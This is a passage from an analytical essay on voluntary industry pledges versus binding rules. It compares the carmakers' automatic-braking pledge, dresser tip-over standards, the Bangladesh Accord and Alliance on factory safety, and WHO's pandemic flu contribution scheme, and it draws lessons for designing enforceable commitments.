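| 2023 | 20 | Over 95% | Already past the target | Over 95% |

All 20 companies therefore met the target by the deadline, although five did so only in the last year. Honda reached 96% in 2021 and slipped to 93% a year later because of supply problems, but IIHS still counted it as having met the pledge. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros can include cars that had automatic brakes. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation that helped to monitor the pledge, listed the brakes as standard on all of the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that they met the agreed test.

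It is harder to say how much of this the pledge caused. Almost every carmaker signed, so there is no group of non-signers to compare them with. Tesla and Volvo were at 100% by 2019, three years before the deadline, and may well have got there without a pledge.

Heavier vehicles can serve as a rough comparison group in place of carmakers that didn't sign. The same pledge gave carmakers three more years, until September 2025, to fit the brakes to vehicles weighing between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. In the year to August 2022, Mercedes-Benz had them on 97% of its light vehicles and none of its heavier ones. Stellantis had them on 96% and 34%, and Ford on 98% and 76%. Only Nissan had them on all its vehicles in both groups. The gap suggests that the deadline made a difference, as does Stellantis's rise from 43% to 96% of light vehicles in the last year before the target applied. But heavier vehicles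 may be harder to equip, and their buyers may care less about the feature, so the pledge may not explain the whole gap.

IIHS forecast in 2016 that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised the figures to 42,000 and 20,000. These are estimates based on how well the brakes work, not counts of crashes avoided. How accurately they measure the pledge's effect depends on how many cars would have had the brakes anyway.

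Several factors might explain why the carmakers kept this promise when chemical firms did so little with theirs. Car buyers got some of the benefit, so a carmaker could advertise the brakes and recover some of the cost. IIHS included its braking test in the criteria for its safety awards, and NHTSA had announced plans to add the technology to its star ratings. Almost every company had joined the pledge, so a carmaker that paid for the equipment did not have to worry much about being undercut by one that hadn't. The insurers behind IIHS also stood to save money from fewer crashes, so IIHS had its own reason to keep monitoring the pledge.

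However, the pass mark was low. By 2022 most manufacturers' standard systems earned a higher rating than the pledge required, and IIHS dropped the test from its awards because it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. The pledge did not require the brakes to detect pedestrians, and IIHS said most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

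The later federal rule goes much further than the pledge. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write the rule, and the agency issued it in April 2024. It requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and at night. Most carmakers were given until September 2029 to comply. Although the carmakers that made the pledge had all met it, the industry's main trade association challenged the stricter rule in court in January 2025.

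### Furniture: when a voluntary standard blocks a rule

A child can pull over a dresser by opening its drawers and climbing on them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted close to 200 children killed by falling clothing storage furniture between 2000 and early 2022. It also estimated that around 5,000 people a year went to emergency departments with injuries from such furniture.

The Consumer Product Safety Act limited the Commission's power to write a rule. It requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard if following the standard would adequately reduce the risk and "substantial compliance" is likely. The Act sets no percentage for substantial compliance. An industry can therefore hold off a mandatory rule by adopting an adequate standard and following it. This puts into law the regulatory threat described in the earlier models.

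ASTM International, a private standards body, published the voluntary standard for dressers. An empty dresser had to stay upright with all its drawers open, and then with one drawer open and a 50-pound weight hanging from it. The weight represented a child up to five years old.

At first, compliance was the problem. In 2016 IKEA recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States after several children had died, and the recalled furniture did not meet the standard. That year the Commission's staff tested 61 units from various makers, and only about half passed. In 2018 they assessed 188, most of them best sellers from large retailers, and 91% passed. The samples differed, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but many people would consider 91% substantial compliance.

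By then the larger concern was that the test didn't reflect how people use dressers. People fill them with clothes and often stand them on carpet, and children open more than one drawer. A child climbing on a drawer also pulls on it with more force than the child's weight alone. The Commission concluded that a unit could pass the test and still tip over in ordinary use, so the standard was inadequate even if every manufacturer followed it.

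Injury figures could not quickly show what the standard had achieved, because families keep dressers for many years. Even if every dresser sold in 2018 had been stable, most of those in children's bedrooms would have been older. An evaluator would need to know how many conforming and non-conforming dressers were in use and how often each kind fell over, but investigators often could not tell whether a dresser involved in an accident had met the standard.

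The Commission began work on a mandatory rule in 2017 and finished it in late 2022. That December, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which parents of children killed by falling furniture had campaigned for. It required tests that account for carpet, loaded and open drawers, and the movements of children weighing up to 60 pounds. It also let the Commission adopt a revised voluntary standard that met those conditions without considering whether firms would comply. ASTM revised its standard, and the new version became compulsory for furniture made on or after 1 September 2023.

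### Conditions under which pledges hold

The braking pledge is the clearest success of the three, and it had advantages that many industries can't copy. Twenty companies made nearly all the cars, and each could be held to one published percentage. The theory predicts cooperation in smaller groups than this, but these firms could recover part of the cost from buyers. Many more companies sell furniture, and anyone who wanted to know whether a particular dresser was stable had to test it.

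King and Lenox describe another small group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to regulate itself. They cite research crediting it with considerably reducing the risk of accidents. The institute assessed its members and twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. It didn't need large penalties of its own because it could report bad operators to a regulator that had them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists similar features in programmes that work, including pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and impartial checks, often by third parties.

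Experience with certified chemical plants suggests that impartial checks have to measure results. A numerical target makes this possible, but Britain's voluntary sugar-reduction programme showed that it doesn't ensure firms will meet the target. Without an agreed measure, even a diligent auditor has little to enforce, and many AI developers' promises to test their models lack one.

Some warning signs are visible before anyone has collected enough data for a statistical study:

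- The promise describes procedures, or uses words like "ongoing" without an amount.
- Members report their own progress, and the organiser publishes only a total for the whole group. General Motors' 29% in 2019 would have been invisible in an industry average.
- No member has ever lost anything for falling short. In a large scheme that has run for years, this is more likely to mean that nobody is enforcing it than that every member has behaved perfectly.
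- Nearly everybody passes. The standard may need raising, as the braking test did by 2022.
- Regulators begin to treat membership as evidence of good behaviour and inspect members less.

### Do pledges bring results sooner than laws?

Supporters of pledges say they take effect sooner than legislation and make a later law easier to pass. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the braking pledge would make the technology standard three years earlier than a rule could. The carmakers met their target six years before the deadline in the 2024 rule. That six-year gap overstates the time saved, because the rule demands far more capable brakes. A rule as modest as the pledge might have taken effect much sooner, but nobody knows whether NHTSA would have written one if the carmakers had refused to sign.

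The pledge probably made the law easier to pass. By the time Congress ordered a rule, 12 of the 20 carmakers had reached the 95% target, so there was little dispute about requiring basic automatic brakes. The later disagreement was about braking at higher speeds and for pedestrians.

The dresser case, by contrast, suggests that a voluntary standard can delay a binding one. ASTM's voluntary standard dates from 2000, and a strong mandatory version took another 23 years. Much of that delay had other causes, including the Commission's slowness, but the law also required the Commission to show that the voluntary standard was inadequate before replacing it. The voluntary standard did eventually help, because Congress was able to use ASTM and a revised version of its test.

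The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is harder to judge. Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft cites an estimate that government laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The programme may have shown legislators what was practical, but it is just as possible that the laws were coming anyway after Bhopal and the association was trying to get ahead of them. On these figures, the programme added less over time, because by 2002 the law already required many of the things members were promising to do.

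A government can try to get the early start without the long delay by deciding in advance what will end the voluntary period. The braking pledge set no interim targets, so Fiat Chrysler could report 14% in 2020 without breaking it. If the agreement had required 50% by that year, and missing the target had automatically led to a federal rule, five carmakers would have triggered the rule. They would also have had a strong reason to start earlier.

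## Choosing between a promise and an enforceable contract

A trigger of that kind depends on a government willing to legislate, but companies can also bind themselves by contract. In 2013, two groups of clothing companies set up factory-safety schemes in Bangladesh within three months of each other. Only one group accepted arbitration, which makes the pair an unusually close comparison.

Both schemes followed the collapse on 24 April 2013 of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka with several garment factories inside. The collapse killed more than 1,100 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but the factory workers still had to go in. Auditors had recently checked two of the factories against a voluntary industry standard (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017, *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*).

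Three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions launched the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, led by Gap and Walmart, followed in July.

Unions and campaigners had drafted a forerunner of the Accord in 2012, but it needed at least four companies to sign and only two did. Gap had helped write the text. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups in the talks, Gap announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme instead. After the collapse, 40 brands signed the Accord at the start and 220 had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. So the disaster probably explains much of the membership of both schemes, whatever their legal form.

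### The terms side by side

The Accord's terms below come mainly from the contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). Most of the Alliance's terms come from Donaghey and Reinecke, who interviewed 69 people involved in or close to the two schemes.

| Term | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, all but one North American |
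| Unions | Signed the contract; up to three of the seven seats on the steering committee | Advisory committee only |
| Disputes | Steering committee, then binding arbitration | No arbitration |
| Length of commitment | Five years | Two years, then a year's notice |
| Orders | Keep up volumes at main suppliers for two years, if commercially viable | No commitment |
| Repairs | Agree terms with main suppliers that make repairs affordable | No firm duty to pay |
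| Yearly fee | By volume, up to $500,000 | By volume, up to $1 million |
| Inspection reports | Public within six weeks | Private at first, later public |
| Factories that refuse to make repairs | Warning, then members must stop buying | Suspension as a supplier to members |

Neither scheme was voluntary for factory owners. An owner who refused to make repairs could lose every customer in the scheme, and in both schemes some owners did. The legal difference was in what bound the brands. The comparison therefore tests whether brands need a contract to keep pressing their suppliers, not whether owners would have made repairs out of goodwill.

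The Alliance wasn't purely a promise either, because its members had a legal duty to pay their fees. Its member agreement set a goal of $50 million over five years, and the Washington Times (2013) reported at the launch that 17 retailers had raised $42 million. The Accord had about $11 million a year, or $55 million over five years, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018). Divided among the factories in each scheme in early 2017, that comes to about $12,400 a year per Alliance factory and $7,000 per Accord factory. The Alliance set aside a tenth of its money for workers who lost wages, so the difference in inspection money was a little smaller. Because both groups made the fee compulsory, we can't tell from these figures how much an unenforceable promise would have raised.

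The Accord's cap on fees favoured the largest buyers. A company that would have owed $2 million based on its share of production paid $500,000, and other members or donors had to make up the difference. Large companies may not have signed without the cap.

The contract also kept confidential which brand bought from which factory. The public could see the list of factories and the state of repairs in each, so customers could tell that a factory was late but not which company to blame. The carmakers' braking pledge had no legal force, but it made each company's performance clearer to the public.

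Some terms of the two agreements became more alike over time. The Accord protected workers who refused to enter a building that they reasonably believed was unsafe. The Alliance had no such clause until its *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (April 2014) added a narrower one, for "an imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life. A worker who sees a crack in a column may find it hard to show that the danger is imminent, as workers at Rana Plaza would have found it the day before the collapse.

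### Who signed which one

Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, used US customs records from parts of 2011 to 2015 to identify companies that could have joined the Accord or the Alliance. They found 1,356 that had received clothing shipments from Bangladesh. Only about 4% of these had joined either one, with 24 in the Accord and 29 in the Alliance, including Fruit of the Loom, which belonged to both.

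The Accord's members received 4% of the shipments by volume, and the Alliance's received 13%. These are low estimates, because some importers hide their names and a shipment may list a logistics firm instead of the retailer. Donaghey and Reinecke put the Alliance members' share of Bangladesh's clothing exports to the United States at 90%. The Alliance's true share is probably well above 13%, but the customs records make 90% hard to believe.

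Companies that sold directly to consumers or bought more from Bangladesh were more likely to join. Companies listed on a stock exchange were about three times as likely as similar private companies to sign the Accord and 15 times as likely to sign the Alliance. Reputation is a likely reason, since shoppers and shareholders can punish a company they recognise. Some universities, including Duke, Columbia and Cornell, required companies making goods under their names to join the Accord (University of California, 2014).

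American companies were 85% less likely to sign the Accord than comparable companies based elsewhere, but no less likely to sign the Alliance. Several had said publicly that the Accord exposed them to too much legal liability. Enforceability therefore seems to have deterred some companies from joining the Accord, although it still attracted seven times as many companies as the Alliance. Because the two groups differed from the start, selection bias affects any comparison of their results.

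The Alliance's easier terms may have extended inspections to factories that the Accord would have missed. In October 2016 the Alliance covered 770 factories, but about half also supplied Accord members and would have been inspected anyway, so the Alliance added at most about 385. It added fewer if some of its members would have signed the Accord without the Alliance as an alternative, though Gap's conduct in 2012 suggests that not all of them would have.

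The Accord and the Alliance together left out most of Bangladesh's garment factories. New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), counted 2,256 factories in the two schemes out of about 7,200 (31%). Those factories employed 3.2 million of the industry's 5.1 million workers (63%). These totals appear to count shared factories twice. If half of the Alliance's factories and workers were also in the Accord, the schemes would have covered nearer 27% of factories and 51% of workers. Thousands of smaller subcontracting factories made clothes for foreign brands with very little oversight.

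### Repair rates almost the same

The two schemes reported their progress within a few weeks of each other in early 2017, nearly four years after they began. *Bangladesh Factory Safety* collected the figures.

| Early 2017 | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under repair or repaired | 1,580 | 676 |
| Share of defects fixed | 75% | 75.2% |
| Factories behind schedule | 94% | 35% |
| Factories that had finished | 7 | 72 |
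| Factories cut off so far | 60 | 145 |

Factories under the Alliance, which had no arbitration and gave unions no vote, had fixed practically the same share of their defects as factories under the Accord. The Alliance had also finished fixing ten times as many factories, despite covering fewer than half as many. Anner, who argues for binding agreements, describes the gains in building safety as dramatic and largely the result of the Accord, but these figures make it hard to credit the Accord's results to its legal force.

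Some of the gap in finished factories comes from how the schemes counted them. Another 51 Accord factories had fixed everything inspectors found on their first visit, but the Accord did not list them as finished. Inspectors kept finding new problems on return visits, and by March 2018 these made up about a third of all the defects the Accord had recorded. Even counting those 51 factories, the Accord had finished fewer than 4% of its factories, while the Alliance had finished more than 10%.

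The Accord's 75% also included repairs that factories had reported but its engineers had not yet checked. How much this matters is clear from Anner's figures for March 2018, when inspectors had recorded 131,953 defects:

Repaired and checked: 97,235 / 131,953 = 74%

Repaired, including those awaiting a check: 108,988 / 131,953 = 83%

The Accord's result changes by nine percentage points depending on the definition used, so a difference of 0.2 points between the schemes doesn't show which one did better. An average also gives a loose wire the same weight as a weak column. By March 2018, factories in the Accord had fixed 87% of electrical defects but only 71% of structural ones, the kind that caused the Rana Plaza collapse.

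The Alliance also dropped far more of its worst factories. It had suspended 145, about 18% of all the factories then in the scheme or already cut off, compared with under 4% for the Accord. The repair percentages cover only factories still taking part, so expelling a bad factory raises the average without making any building safer. If the expelled factories had fixed half of their defects, and every factory had started with the same number, counting them would lower the Alliance's rate to about 71% and the Accord's to 74%. This adjustment is too small to put the Accord clearly ahead.

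Expulsion can also harm workers. A brand that stops buying from a dangerous factory can no longer press its owner to repair it, and the staff may keep working there to fill orders for other buyers.

The factories that belonged to both schemes make the comparison harder still. If pressure from the Accord got a shared factory to install fire doors, the Alliance could report the same doors. Suppose shared factories had fixed 90% of their defects, again with an equal number of defects in each factory. To produce the published averages, factories only in the Accord would have fixed about 70% and those only in the Alliance about 60%. The same averages could also be consistent with a gap in the Alliance's favour. A fair test would leave out the shared factories, but the published totals do not allow that.

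Competition with the Accord may also have improved the Alliance. Donaghey and Reinecke argue that campaigners and reporters judged both schemes by the standard the Accord set, and that the Alliance had to match parts of it to be credible. The two schemes agreed on common technical standards, with help from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), and accepted each other's inspections at shared factories. Student protesters in the United States attacked the Alliance for excluding workers' representatives. Without a rival contract and public scrutiny, a promise by retailers might well have achieved less.

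So the near-tie shows only that brands under this much pressure could get three-quarters of the defects fixed without arbitration over their own conduct, not that legal force was useless. An organiser can't count on the same conditions, which included more than 1,100 deaths, worldwide publicity and a stricter scheme operating alongside.

Both schemes later improved their results. By the autumn of 2018, factories in the Accord had fixed nearly 90% of the defects that inspectors found on their first visits, according to Ahlquist and Mosley. That December, the Alliance reported that 428 factories had completed every material item on their repair plans. These figures don't show which scheme ended ahead, because the first is a share of defects and the second is a count of factories.

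### When wages were due

The Alliance was faster than the Accord at paying workers whose factories closed. It paid up to two months' wages directly from its own fund, often within days. Factory owners owed the workers another two months' wages, but it is unclear how often they paid.

Workers under the Accord could claim more money, up to six months' wages for a temporary closure and four for a permanent one. But the money had to come from the factory owner, and unions had to negotiate each case separately. Of eight factories that had closed permanently when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote, workers at one had received the full amount, workers at three had received two to three months' wages, and the other four cases were still open. Some trade unionists, including Accord signatories, told Donaghey and Reinecke that they preferred the Alliance's speed.

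This result depended more on whether the money was already available than on legal form. The Alliance had collected it in advance, while the Accord relied on a later payment from an owner who had just lost a business. When payments are urgent, a modest existing fund can be more useful than a larger claim against someone unable or unwilling to pay.

The Accord did more than the Alliance for workers who lost their jobs after complaining about safety. At the Dress and Dismatic factory in Dhaka, managers forced out nine workers after union members reported overloaded floors. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay, and the factory complied to keep its customers. At another factory, BEO Apparel, the owner refused a similar order and closed the business. The Alliance ran a telephone helpline, which took nearly 100,000 calls in its first two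 years or so, roughly a fifth of them about safety. But if a factory punished a worker for speaking up, the Alliance let each brand decide whether to keep buying from it.

### What it took to enforce the contract

In 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the Accord's arbitration clause to bring claims against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The unions alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed to terms that made the repairs affordable. In September 2017, the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims.

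Both brands then settled. In December 2017, the first agreed to pay an undisclosed sum to support repairs at its 200 suppliers. In January 2018, the second agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for safety work at its 150 suppliers and $300,000 for a union fund that supports workers in supply chains. Confidentiality terms kept both companies' names secret.

A public promise would not have given the unions this route. Donaghey and Reinecke describe an earlier case in California, where campaigners sued Walmart on behalf of workers over breaches of its supplier code of conduct. Walmart told the court that the code existed to protect its own reputation, and the workers therefore had no standing to sue.

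The $2 million settlement was still small compared with the cost of repairs. It came to about $13,300 for each of the 150 factories, or 4% to 5% of the $250,000 to $350,000 that *Bangladesh Factory Safety* gives as the cost of a full set of repairs per factory. Many of the factories had presumably done part of the work by then, so the settlement may have covered a larger share of what remained.

The deterrent was also weaker than it seemed from the headlines. With two cases among about 220 signatories in five years, the average company had less than a 1% chance of facing a claim. If a typical claim cost $2.3 million, the expected cost over those five years averaged about $21,000 per company, less than half of the Accord's average yearly fee. The risk was rightly much higher for companies far behind on their repairs than for those nearly finished, because unions don't choose targets at random.

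The second settlement came four months before the five-year contract ended, which limited what the cases could change. The unions closed both cases in July 2018. Because the brands settled, the tribunal never decided how much a company had to do to make repairs "financially feasible", so brands still could not tell from the cases how much they owed. The cases did show that unions could bring a claim and get money, and union leaders said the settlements proved that brands could not ignore their duties.

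### The factory owners' bill

Bangladeshi factory owners complained that foreign companies had written the rules and left the owners to pay. They had a case, because the Accord's budget covered engineers, training and administration but not repairs such as fire doors or stronger columns. At $300,000 each, repairs at 1,600 Accord factories would cost $480 million, nearly nine times the scheme's whole five-year budget. The Lincoln Daily News reported that the Worker Rights Consortium, a campaigning group, had guessed early on that repairs could cost as much as $600,000 per factory.

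Factory owners were also getting less for their clothes. Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers sold to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza. He also surveyed 223 factories, whose profit margins averaged 7.7% in 2016. A factory with that margin needs $3.9 million in sales to pay for a $300,000 repair out of profit.

The brands' side had a reasonable answer to part of this. The inspection standards followed Bangladesh's own building code, so owners were largely paying to meet rules they should already have been following. Accord members also promised steady orders for two years, which makes borrowing easier, and both schemes worked with lenders such as the International Finance Corporation to offer loans. Brands and unions agreed that owners should not be able to keep the profits and leave others to deal with the consequences.

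But the owner still has to repay a loan, and the promise about affordable terms does not seem to have kept prices from falling. In Anner's survey, European buyers, who made up much of the Accord's membership, paid 9% less in 2016 than in 2011. Part of that fall may have come before the Accord began, but it still suggests that a company's buying department can undermine a commitment its safety staff signed.

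The Accord set a formula and a yearly maximum for the inspection budget, and the inspectors received their money. Brands were also supposed to make repairs affordable, but the Accord didn't specify an amount or how brands sharing a factory should divide the cost, so they could free ride on one another. Making such a vague clause enforceable is less useful because a tribunal must first decide what it requires. A fixed contribution per garment, or a share of each repair bill based on orders, would have been easier to enforce, though fewer companies might have signed.

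### After the first five years

The Accord's renewal showed which companies still wanted a contract after the disaster had faded from the news. The unions and brands negotiated a successor for 2018 to 2021, and 121 companies had signed it by March 2018. They were about 55% of the Accord's members but bought from 79% of its factories. Smaller buyers were slower to sign, as free-riding theory predicts. A year later 192 companies had signed, so most of those missing in March 2018 had delayed rather than refused.

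The host country was the harder problem. In May 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to stop work by November, and the Supreme Court then suspended the order. The government maintained that its own inspectors were ready to take over. An arbitrator in The Hague can bind a retailer in Germany but can't give the retailer's inspectors the right to work in Dhaka. Factory owners had no vote in the Accord, which had made it easier to hold them to account but also gave them a strong reason to want it gone.

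The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and some of its former members set up Nirapon, a locally managed organisation, to continue part of the monitoring and training. In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a local body in which factory owners, brands and unions share control, took over the Accord's operations in Bangladesh. This gave the owners a direct say over inspections of their own factories.

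The brands' own obligations stayed in a separate contract with the unions. Since 2021 this has been the International Accord, which keeps binding arbitration and which the signatories extended to Pakistan in 2023. Pakistan had no disaster like Rana Plaza that year to push companies to sign, so the extension suggests that organisers can take an existing contract, budget and staff of engineers to a second country without waiting for one.

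## Making payment the price of access

Most of the brands in Bangladesh signed after a disaster, and a company that stayed out could still buy clothes there. A company that wants to make a pandemic flu vaccine has a stronger reason to deal with WHO, because it needs viruses and test materials from WHO's laboratory network. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011, manufacturers that use the network pay a yearly contribution in return, and recipients outside it sign a supply contract when they receive virus samples.

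The Framework grew out of a dispute over who benefited from the network. Countries gave it their viruses, and its laboratories supplied manufacturers with strains for vaccines, but the manufacturers owed nothing in return. According to *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, a set of notes by the campaign group People's Health Movement, the countries often couldn't get the vaccines because they were unavailable or too expensive. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu in protest. The network depends on donated viruses, so governments needed a deal that gave countries a reason to keep sending them.

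### From a patient's sample to a supply contract

The process starts when a laboratory finds that a patient has a flu virus different enough from the seasonal ones to cause a pandemic. The country then sends a sample to one of WHO's specialist centres. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011) says that countries "should" do this rapidly for all such cases, "as feasible". By sending the sample, a country agrees that the centre may pass it on under the Framework's standard agreements.

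The centre studies the virus and may turn it into a candidate vaccine virus, a modified strain that manufacturers can use to develop a vaccine. Laboratories inside the network exchange materials under one set of terms. A vaccine company, university or other outside recipient must sign a separate contract with WHO, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2).

WHO's *Influenza* (2024) describes the SMTA2 as a legally binding advance supply contract. A vaccine or antiviral maker promises WHO a percentage of what it produces during the next pandemic, as it produces it. The company can donate the products or reserve them for WHO to buy at an affordable price. It can also offer licences to its technology (Saez, 2013, *WHO Fine-Tuning Pandemic Flu Preparedness Strategy, Use Of Industry Contributions*). Because the promise is a percentage, the company doesn't owe doses it fails to produce.

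The yearly payment, called the Partnership Contribution, is in addition to the contract. The Framework's main parts differ in legal force and in what triggers them.

| Part | Who has to act | Legal force | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus sharing | Governments | Recommendation | A human case of a flu virus with pandemic potential |
| Partnership Contribution | Manufacturers | Recommendation, followed by an invoice | Use of the network's materials, services or information |
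| SMTA2 | Companies and institutions outside the network | Binding contract with WHO | Receipt of virus materials |

WHO's member states adopted the Framework under Article 23 of the organisation's constitution, which covers recommendations. A recommendation by governments cannot by itself oblige a company to pay WHO, but the SMTA2 can because the company signs it.

None of this applies to seasonal flu viruses, although the same network tracks them. A company can therefore collect the strain for next winter's vaccine without promising WHO any doses. The Framework would have more leverage if WHO could also withhold seasonal strains.

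### Dividing US$28 million

The Framework sets the total contribution at half of the network's running costs. The yearly US$28 million is based on running costs of about US$56.5 million in 2010, according to WHO's plan for 2024 to 2030, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*.

To find out who should pay, WHO sends a yearly questionnaire to existing contributors, organisations that do flu research and everyone it has recorded as receiving virus materials. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) covers the past 15 years. A company owes money if it both made flu products and used the network in that period, so it can't take a virus this year and avoid next year's bill by saying it has stopped using the network. In 2013, WHO started with almost 200 companies and decided that just under 40 had to pay. The chair of WHO's advisory group told Saez that most of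 them accepted the amounts they were assigned.

Each company's amount depends on its sales. WHO also considers each manufacturer's "nature and capacities", so actual bills may not follow sales exactly, but a simplified version shows how the arrangement works. Suppose that all the contributors together sell $5 billion of flu products and split the bill in proportion:

Company's payment = $28 million × (its flu sales / all contributors' flu sales)

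A company with $500 million in sales has a tenth of the total and pays $2.8 million, while a company with $5 million pays $28,000. Both pay 0.56% of their sales, so the charge gives neither a price advantage.

If the larger company stays off WHO's list, the others have to raise the same $28 million from $4.5 billion in sales, and the small company's bill rises to about $31,100. Fixing the total therefore gives contributors a reason to tell WHO about a competitor it has missed, but the total stays the same when the industry grows. A fixed rate of 0.56% would bring in more as sales rose, but companies would have less reason to look for non-payers.

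Manufacturers helped to shape the formula. In September 2012 the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) proposed a charge on companies' combined revenue from pandemic and seasonal flu products, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012). An executive at the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur said the industry had spent six months on the proposal, and trade groups for biotechnology and diagnostics companies supported it. Including seasonal revenue is sensible because a charge on pandemic products alone would raise little in most years and a great deal in a few.

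WHO gives 10% of the contribution, or $2.8 million a year, to the office that runs the Framework. It puts 30% of the remainder, about $7.6 million, into a reserve for the next pandemic. The other $17.6 million pays for preparation, mainly in countries with weak laboratories, regulators or emergency plans. Much of a manufacturer's payment therefore supports laboratories and health agencies that it may never deal with, so the payment isn't simply a fee for the service it receives.

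### Nearly all the money, often late

Companies first paid in 2012, before anyone had agreed on a formula. IFPMA reported that its members had given more than $18 million for that year, roughly two-thirds of the $28 million target, and that one antiviral manufacturer had given $4 million of this.

Once WHO began sending invoices, companies paid almost everything they owed. By June 2023, WHO had received between 97% and 99% of the amount due for each year from 2013 to 2021, according to its progress report, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023). About $6 million of the $252 million due over those nine years remained unpaid.

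The same report puts total payments since the start at $282.9 million, and the yearly percentages account for all but about $18 million of that. The remainder is a rough estimate of what was paid for 2012. IFPMA's members had given about that much for the year, so companies outside the federation seem to have paid little or nothing until WHO billed them.

The difference between voluntary payments and invoices was therefore around $9 million a year. The comparison is imperfect because 2012 was the scheme's first year and companies didn't yet know their shares. The IFPMA members also knew that a formula was coming, and may have given some of the money to show good faith while they negotiated it. Without that prospect, they might have given less.

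Companies were much less reliable about paying on time. WHO received 55% of the 2021 contribution and 52% of the 2022 contribution within the year of the invoice, against a target of 100%. The timing of the invoices explains part of this. WHO sent the 2023 invoices at the end of June, so a company that took seven months to pay would have missed the target. But by June 2023 WHO had collected only 68% of the 2022 contribution, leaving about $9 million outstanding.

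The delays don't seem to have held up much of the work. By June 2023, WHO had $29.9 million of the $30 million it had budgeted for preparation in 2022 and 2023, and had spent $18.3 million. The office that runs the Framework had only $4.2 million of its planned $5.9 million, but it hadn't spent all of that either. A 52% collection rate would be much harder to manage in a scheme that has to pay wages or compensation each month.

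WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that companies had paid a total of $350 million by December 2025. If the yearly amount due stayed at $28 million, that is about 91% of everything due since 2013. Much of the shortfall is probably recent invoices that companies will pay late.

This is a very good record for a charge that rests on a recommendation. One explanation is that companies risked losing access if they didn't pay. The average bill for the nearly 40 payers was about $700,000 a year, a small cost for a large manufacturer that wants early access to a pandemic strain. But companies may also have paid because the list of payers was short, a trade federation had publicly committed itself, and the formula charged their competitors too. The collection figures can't show how many would have paid without the risk of losing access.

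The high collection rate also depends on an amount due that WHO calculated from 2010 costs. By 2018, according to PHM, the network's estimated running cost was $122 million. Under the original rule, the companies' share was half the running cost, or $61 million, so they were paying less than half of their share even when they paid every invoice. WHO's advisers discussed updating both the total and the formula in March 2023, but the total is still $28 million. Designers can avoid this problem by writing a regular adjustment into the original agreement, when companies don't yet know whether it will cost them more.

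### Whether the money added anything

In 2013 companies and campaigners both warned WHO's advisers that governments might treat the contributions as a substitute for their usual spending on preparedness. If a government cuts its laboratory budget by a dollar for every dollar WHO sends, the scheme adds nothing to that country's preparedness spending, even if companies pay their contributions in full.

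In 2017, WHO's member states asked its external auditor to examine the contribution funds. The auditor generally approved of how WHO was handling them and made some recommendations, which WHO accepted. This helped answer concerns about misuse, but an audit of WHO's accounts can't show what governments would have spent without the money.

WHO's best evidence of an effect comes from vaccine approvals. During the 2009 flu pandemic, 21 countries that were eligible for vaccines through WHO didn't authorise or accept them. WHO later used contribution money to train regulators in 48 countries, and by the end of June 2021, 47 of them had authorised at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Of the 45 countries with data on timing, 87% had done so within 15 days of WHO's emergency listing. Nine of the ten countries in the programme that had gone without pandemic flu vaccines in 2009 authorised a COVID-19 vaccine.

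The training may well have helped, but COVID-19 was far deadlier than the 2009 flu and put governments under much more pressure to approve a vaccine quickly. A comparison with similar countries that got no training would be a better test.

### Why companies paid more readily than they signed

The supply contracts started more slowly. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Plan For Pandemic Flu Proceeds With Questions* (2013) reported the first SMTA2, with GlaxoSmithKline, about 20 months after governments adopted the Framework. WHO was negotiating with as many as six large manufacturers at the time. By 2022, 14 of the 32 vaccine and antiviral makers (44%) had a contract, two fewer than the target for 2023.

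WHO now counts more than 100 signed SMTA2s. If the number of vaccine and antiviral makers among the signatories is still about 32, at least two-thirds of the contracts must be with other recipients, such as universities and diagnostics companies, which can offer useful help but can't supply tens of millions of doses.

The 44% figure probably understates how much of the industry's output is under contract. In 2023 WHO estimated that it had secured about 10% of future pandemic vaccine production, or more than 420 million doses. If each vaccine maker that signed had promised 12.5% of its output, together they would have to make 80% of the world's supply for WHO's share to reach 10%. The contracts may cover most production even though fewer than half of the companies have signed. By December 2025 WHO's share had risen to about 11%.

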